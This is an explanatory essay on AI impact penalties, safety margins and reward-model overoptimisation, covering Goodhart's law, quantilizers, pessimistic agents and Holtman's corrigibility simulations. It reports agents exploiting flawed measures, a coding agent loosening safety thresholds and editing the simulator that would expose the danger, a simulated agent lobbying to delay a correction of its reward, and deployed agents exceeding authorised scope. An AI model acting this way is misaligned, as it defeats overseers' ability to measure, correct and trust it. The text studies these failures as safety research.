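An impact penalty tries to steer an AI towards a harmless plan but, unlike a limit on intelligence, doesn't restrict how well the AI can search for plans. The biggest difference between this and a safety factor is that the AI chooses its plan, while a load doesn't choose anything. A plan scores higher if the impact measure underestimates its impact, so mistakes in the measure influence what the AI does even if it has no hostile aim.

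Lindner and colleagues give the example of an AI that runs a chemical plant, earning reward for production and losing reward for the mass of waste it releases. Suppose one reaction earns 10 points and gives off 5 kg of harmless gas, while another earns 10 points and gives off 2 kg of poison. Without a penalty, the two reactions tie. With a penalty of λ per kilogram, they score 10 − 5λ and 10 − 2λ, so the AI chooses the poisonous reaction when λ is between 0 and 5, and shuts the plant when λ is above 5.

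### A search through many plans

A designer might notice that the weight of waste is a bad measure of harm, but purely random measurement errors are enough to cause trouble if the agent compares many plans.

Suppose harm starts at a true impact of 100, and the designers allow any plan with a measured impact of up to 50, a safety factor of 2. (A fixed limit is simpler to analyse than a penalty, and Lindner and colleagues note that the two can lead to the same choice.) The measurement error follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 15.

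A plan with a true impact of 100 passes only if the measure reads at least 50 too low, an error of 3.33 standard deviations. The probability of this is Φ(−3.33), or about 0.0004. For a single plan, this roughly matches the Eurocode's reliability target for structures whose failure has low consequences.

Now suppose the agent finds 10,000 such plans, with independent errors. The chance that at least one passes is

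$$1 - (1 - 0.0004)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.99$$

using the unrounded probability of 0.00043. On average, about four harmful plans pass. If one of them earns more than the safe plans do, as a damaging shortcut often would, the agent takes it. Reactor analysts use the same formula to make sure that their 59 runs include a bad case, but here it works against the designers.

The designers could lower the limit until the chance that any harmful plan passes is 0.0004 again:

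| Harmful plans considered | Chance that at least one passes at a limit of 50 | Limit needed to restore 0.0004 | Safety factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04% | 50 | 2 |
| 100 | 4% | 33 | 3 |
| 10,000 | 99% | 20 | 5 |
| 1,000,000 | nearly 100% | 8 | 12.5 |
| 100,000,000 | nearly 100% | below zero | none is enough |

The largest error among $n$ plans grows slowly with $n$, roughly as $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}$ for normal errors with standard deviation $\sigma$. The average worst underestimate is about 38 among 100 plans, 58 among 10,000 and 73 among a million. But the margin cannot exceed 100, the distance from zero to harm, so with enough plans the designers can no longer make it large enough.

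Lowering the limit also blocks more useful plans. A harmless plan with a true impact of 30 passes 91% of the time when the limit is 50, but only about 25% of the time when it is 20.

The 99% chance that a harmful plan passes assumes that the plans' errors are independent, but similar plans usually share errors. If the 10,000 plans fell into 100 groups, each with a single shared error, the chance would be 4%. However, a capable agent doesn't have to try plans at random. If its model of the world includes the measure, it can go straight to the kind of plan that the measure underrates, as the chemical plant's AI does, and then the number of plans no longer indicates the danger.

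Engineers also have to allow for many trials, since a bridge meets thousands of storms, and they design it for the worst one they expect over decades. But unlike storms, an AI's attempts to get past a margin can increase with computing power and concentrate where the designers made mistakes.

### Heavier tails

Extreme errors are very rare under a normal distribution but much more common under a heavy-tailed one, even if typical errors are the same size. For example, the error could follow Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard heavy-tailed distribution, scaled to the same standard deviation of 15.

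A single harmful plan now passes with a probability of 0.0052, 12 times higher than before. Among 100 harmful plans, the chance that at least one passes is 40%, and among 10,000, about 52 pass on average. To bring the chance back to 0.0004 for a single plan, the limit would have to be about 118 below the point of harm, which would make the limit negative. For 10,000 plans, it would have to be about 2,560 below the point of harm.

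The tail also determines how much a wider margin slows the search. With normal errors, lowering the limit from 50 to 20 means the agent must try about 21 million plans on average, instead of about 2,300, to find a harmful one that passes. With the heavy-tailed errors, the average rises only from about 190 to 750. A wider margin therefore works somewhat like extra rounds in a cipher when errors are normal, but it helps little when they are heavy-tailed.

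Nobody knows how the errors in a real impact measure are distributed. Heavy tails are a reasonable worry, because a measure that leaves out a whole kind of harm is wrong by the full size of that harm, and the worst harms are far larger than typical ones.

### Over-optimised reward models

Developers of language models often collect human judgements of which of two answers is better, train a reward model to predict them, and then train the language model to score highly on the reward model, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The reward model predicts these judgements imperfectly, and researchers have observed that optimising too hard for high scores eventually makes the answers worse. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

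Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy models on its judgements and optimised language models against the proxies. In one method, best-of-n sampling, the language model writes $n$ answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest.

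The researchers measured how far this moves the model from its original behaviour by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If $P$ is the new distribution of answers and $Q$ the original one, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

For best-of-n it is about $\ln n - 1$ when $n$ is large. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

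where α and β are constants fitted to each proxy model. The score rises, peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and then falls, although the proxy's own score keeps rising. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the peak would come at about 1,400 answers, and choosing among 60,000 would give a worse result. Gao and colleagues proposed the formula after seeing data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

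Larger proxies and more training data reduced the problem, but a penalty on KL divergence did not. For a given divergence, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty only stopped the optimisation earlier. If an impact penalty behaved the same way, a higher λ would make the agent exploit the measure less, but the measure would be just as easy to exploit.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mostly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, longer answers may usually be better in the training data, so the proxy keeps rewarding length after extra length stops helping. Random error alone doesn't explain the fall. If the error is normal and independent of quality, part of any gain in the proxy's score is luck, but the gold score still rises.

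Later work found a similar pattern elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that it also appears when developers train directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, studied how much data a wider search requires. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, up to 300,000 comparisons, and a choice among as many as 8,192 answers to each test prompt. In their theory, the best possible gain in quality is

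$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread in quality between answers, and $p$ is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The measured peaks closely fitted this square root of a logarithm, though a plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy.

The formula implies that the permitted divergence should grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data. For best-of-n, ten times as many comparisons would justify choosing from about ten times as many candidates. Starting from 300,000 comparisons, this would raise the achievable quality by only about 9%.

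These experiments tested measures of quality, not impact, and used a model in place of humans. They are still relevant to impact penalties, because in both cases a search ranks options by an approximate score. They suggest that the permitted amount of search should depend on how much evidence supports the score. No safety factor on impact currently takes this into account.

### Penalising unfamiliar behaviour

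A KL penalty resembles an impact penalty, but it penalises departures from the original model's behaviour rather than changes to the world. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that it can fail completely when the reward model's error is heavy-tailed. Some behaviours then earn an arbitrarily high score at a KL divergence close to zero, while being no more useful than the original model's.

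Suppose the original model scores above any large number $t$ with probability $1/t^3$, so it scores above 1,000 once in a billion answers. A new model that does so 1% of the time gains at least 10 points on average, with a KL divergence from the original of about 0.15. If it instead scores above a million once in 100,000 answers, the gain is still at least 10, but the divergence is only about 0.0003. The same gain therefore requires less and less divergence as exploits become rarer and more extreme. With a normal distribution, the same gain requires more divergence as $t$ rises, because extreme scores are so improbable for the original model.

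Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, weakening the KL penalty leads to ever more useful behaviour. In the two open reward models they examined, scores looked light-tailed. They also searched for text with unusually high scores, but a model that used the best example 1% of the time would have gained only 0.026 points, at a KL divergence of about 13. Their search covered a tiny part of all possible text.

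The assumption that a measure's errors are independent of what it measures is harder to defend. Gao and colleagues found that quality fell under heavy optimisation, and Kwa and colleagues think this happened because the errors depended on quality. Suppose an impact measure is exact for harmless plans and errs only on harmful ones, equally often in each direction. It is then right on average for every kind of plan, but the very lowest readings all belong to harmful plans.

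Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan proposed measuring divergence by how often the agent and the original visit each situation, rather than how often they choose each action, because a single unusual action can take the agent into situations that the original never meets. In *Correlated Proxies* (2025) they also replaced KL with the chi-squared divergence, which sums $(P-Q)^2/Q$ over all situations. They reported that this prevented reward hacking, their term for exploiting a flawed reward, better than the usual penalty across four settings, including RLHF.

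The chi-squared divergence blocks the trick above. Raising the probability of a one-in-a-billion event to 1% incurs a penalty of 0.01² ÷ 10⁻⁹, or 100,000, and the more extreme version incurs a penalty of 100 million, so the penalty grows as exploits get rarer. This protection requires the error to have finite variance, which very heavy-tailed errors don't have. Kwa and colleagues note that their result also applies to a KL penalty on how often the AI visits each situation, so comparing those visits isn't enough by itself.

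### Competence as the source of danger

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent optimising a fixed, outcome-based objective causes a catastrophe, although random behaviour would be safe. In the paper's example, an electricity company rewards a coding agent for reducing outages. Most outages happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold and a protective system switches something off. The agent reduces outages by loosening the thresholds, then edits the simulator that would have revealed the danger, which a clumsy agent couldn't have done. The agent would have removed an engineering margin because the objective counted the outages the margin caused but not the protection it provided.

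Their main theorem sets a minimum on how much information about people's preferences the objective must contain to be safe:

$$I \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(v)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\varepsilon)\big)$$

$I$ is measured in bits, and $p$ is the highest chance, averaged over the environments the agent might face, that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. $v$ is the lowest acceptable result, ε is roughly the result of optimising an arbitrary objective, and Bern(v) stands for an event with probability $v$. If $v$ is 0.5, ε is 0.01 and $p$ is one in a million, the minimum $I$ is about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes, which any company could supply. Marklund and colleagues expect real values to be far worse, and suggest that one complete outcome might take terabytes to describe and that a safe objective might have to cover millions or billions of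 outcomes.

The theorem also assumes that learning how good one outcome is gives no information about the others. An extension lets the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not at all between groups. Real reward models generalise better than this, since the ones Aouad and colleagues trained improved answers to prompts that were not in their training data. The theorem therefore identifies a way competence can be dangerous, but it does not show that practical objectives fall short of the minimum.

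Marklund and colleagues also prove that, however little information an objective can contain, there is some objective that does better than random behaviour when optimised to a limited degree. They call this Goldilocks' law. It shows that a useful amount of optimisation exists but doesn't provide a way to find it.

In 2022, Gao and colleagues wrote that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that their formulas might break down for stronger models. In 2026, deployed agents went beyond the scope their operators had authorised. Those incidents make it harder to assume that agents will keep to the kinds of plans their designers had in mind, though they didn't test an impact penalty.

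### Limiting the search

Designers can limit how selective the agent is instead of widening the margin. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a way to do this in *Quantilizers* (2016). Designers first choose a reference behaviour, such as the plans that competent people would produce for the task. The agent ranks these plans by score and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$, with probability proportional to how often the reference behaviour would produce it.

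Let $\gamma(a)$ be the probability that the reference behaviour produces plan $a$. The plans in the top fraction have a total probability of $q$, so the quantilizer picks each of them with probability $\gamma(a)/q$ and never picks the rest. Its probability $\pi(a)$ for any plan is therefore at most $\gamma(a)/q$. For any cost $c(a)$ that is never negative,

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a)$$

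The expected harm is at most $1/q$ times that of the reference behaviour. This bound doesn't require knowing what the harm is, and it holds even if the score has heavy-tailed errors or ranks every harmful plan at the top.

This makes $1/q$ something like a safety factor. Suppose the reference behaviour causes a disaster in one task in a million, and the designers will accept one in 14,000, the Eurocode's figure for an ordinary building. They can then allow a factor of about 71, so the agent may choose from the top 1.4% of plans. To show with 95% confidence that the reference rate is no higher than one in a million, they would need about 3 million tasks without a disaster.

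A quantilizer's safety depends on its reference behaviour, because it may be up to $1/q$ times as dangerous. If only one human plan in a billion would solve the problem, $q$ has to be about one in a billion for the agent to find it, and the bound is then too loose to be useful. The bound also covers only a single choice. If an agent quantilizes each of ten successive decisions with $q$ = 0.1, the bound on the whole sequence rises to 10 billion times the expected harm of the reference behaviour, so designers would have to quantilize over complete plans.

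A quantilizer may also gain little. Kwa and colleagues prove a theorem about an agent that picks at random among options scoring above a threshold, which is essentially what a quantilizer does. If the errors in the score are independent of true value and sufficiently heavy-tailed, the agent's average result returns to that of the reference behaviour as the threshold rises. Making $q$ smaller then increases the possible harm without improving the work.

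### Assuming the worst

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), by Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter, describes an agent that keeps many models of how the world might work. It sets aside the least plausible ones and rates each plan by the worst result any remaining model predicts. When no plan looks good enough, it can hand the decision to a mentor, such as a person.

Holtman's robot with pink polka dots, which the agent wrongly expected to slip past the sensors, shows how pessimism could help. Suppose an agent gives 90% probability to a model in which the sensors almost never detect the painted robot, and 10% to one in which they detect every robot. Cheating gains 10,000 points and being detected loses 20,000. If the agent averages the models, it expects to gain about 8,000 points and sends the robot in. If it is pessimistic and considers both models, it sees a possible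 loss of 10,000 and keeps the robot out.

The degree of pessimism sets how much of the total probability the remaining models must cover. At 95%, the agent keeps both models, but at 80% it drops the second and sends the robot in. This setting is a margin too, and designers have no obvious data for choosing it.

Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, never cause a kind of event that has not happened before, even if its designers can't describe the kind they fear. Over time, it also does at least about as well as its mentor while asking for help less and less. The proof assumes that one of the models the agent starts with describes the world correctly. The guarantee doesn't cover harms that have a precedent, including any the mentor has caused. The agent is also a mathematical ideal that would need far too much computation to build.

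A practical version is to score each plan with several models and rely on the more cautious scores. Aouad and colleagues note that such methods can reduce over-optimisation. But Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues found in 2023 that groups of reward models still shared errors, so some exploits scored well on all of them. In the search example, suppose the error's standard deviation of 15 comes from two independent parts, one shared by all measures with a standard deviation of 12 and one separate for each measure with a standard deviation of 9. Averaging very many measures removes only the separate part. The chance that at least one of 10,000 harmful plans passes then falls from 99% to 14%, and adding more measures can't lower it further.

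### Revising the limits

Designers can also correct the measure as they discover exploits, much as cryptographers respond to new attacks. Gao and colleagues calculated that if developers split the same total distance $d$ into $k$ equal stages, and trained a new reward model on fresh judgements for each stage, the final gold score in reinforcement learning would rise by $\beta d \ln k$. Going from one stage to ten would add about $2.3\beta d$. The researchers didn't test this prediction, which assumes that the fitted constants stay the same across stages.

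People can correct the measure only if they notice the exploit in time and the agent doesn't resist the correction. Holtman studied resistance with a simulated car factory. The agent initially received twice as much reward for a petrol car as for an electric one, but after the sixth step people would change the reward so that petrol cars lost points. The agent could build slightly fewer cars and use the spare resources to lobby for a delay. When each act of lobbying delayed the change by two steps, the agent lobbied often enough to prevent the change for all 25 steps of the simulation.

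Holtman then added a balancing term, which gives the agent exactly what it expects to lose from a change in its reward. The agent no longer gained anything by delaying the change, and it never lobbied, however effective lobbying was. This removes one obstacle in a model where the compensation is exact. Holtman also warns that the discovery of a loophole may not be "a survivable event for the humans involved". Marklund and colleagues add that designers can patch any failure they have identified, but there are too many possible failures to rule out in advance. A cipher's users are better placed, because researchers usually publish an attack long before anyone can carry it out.

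### Weaker agents

The analogy with engineering largely holds when an agent compares only a few plans. In the search example with normally distributed errors, a safety factor of 2 keeps the chance of a harmful choice below 1% for up to 23 harmful plans. A margin then covers the errors much as it covers ordinary variation in steel.

But a long search can produce a simple agent. The agent that put the rescued vase back on its conveyor belt, for example, had trained for 10,000 rounds. The number of agents matters too, since a thousand copies that each consider ten different harmful plans are together as likely to find one that passes as a single agent that considers 10,000.

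General ability may also matter less than how hard the agent optimises against the measure. Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger model started better and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. They tested only these two sizes, both small by current standards.

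Greater ability can also make an impact measure too strict. Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent with a very accurate model of the world could predict that almost any movement will eventually change the weather. Every action would then have a large measured impact, and the agent would do nothing. If the designers lowered λ until the agent acted again, the penalty might no longer deter it from causing a hurricane. A value of λ that suited a weaker agent could therefore be too strict or too weak for its successor, even with the same task and formula.
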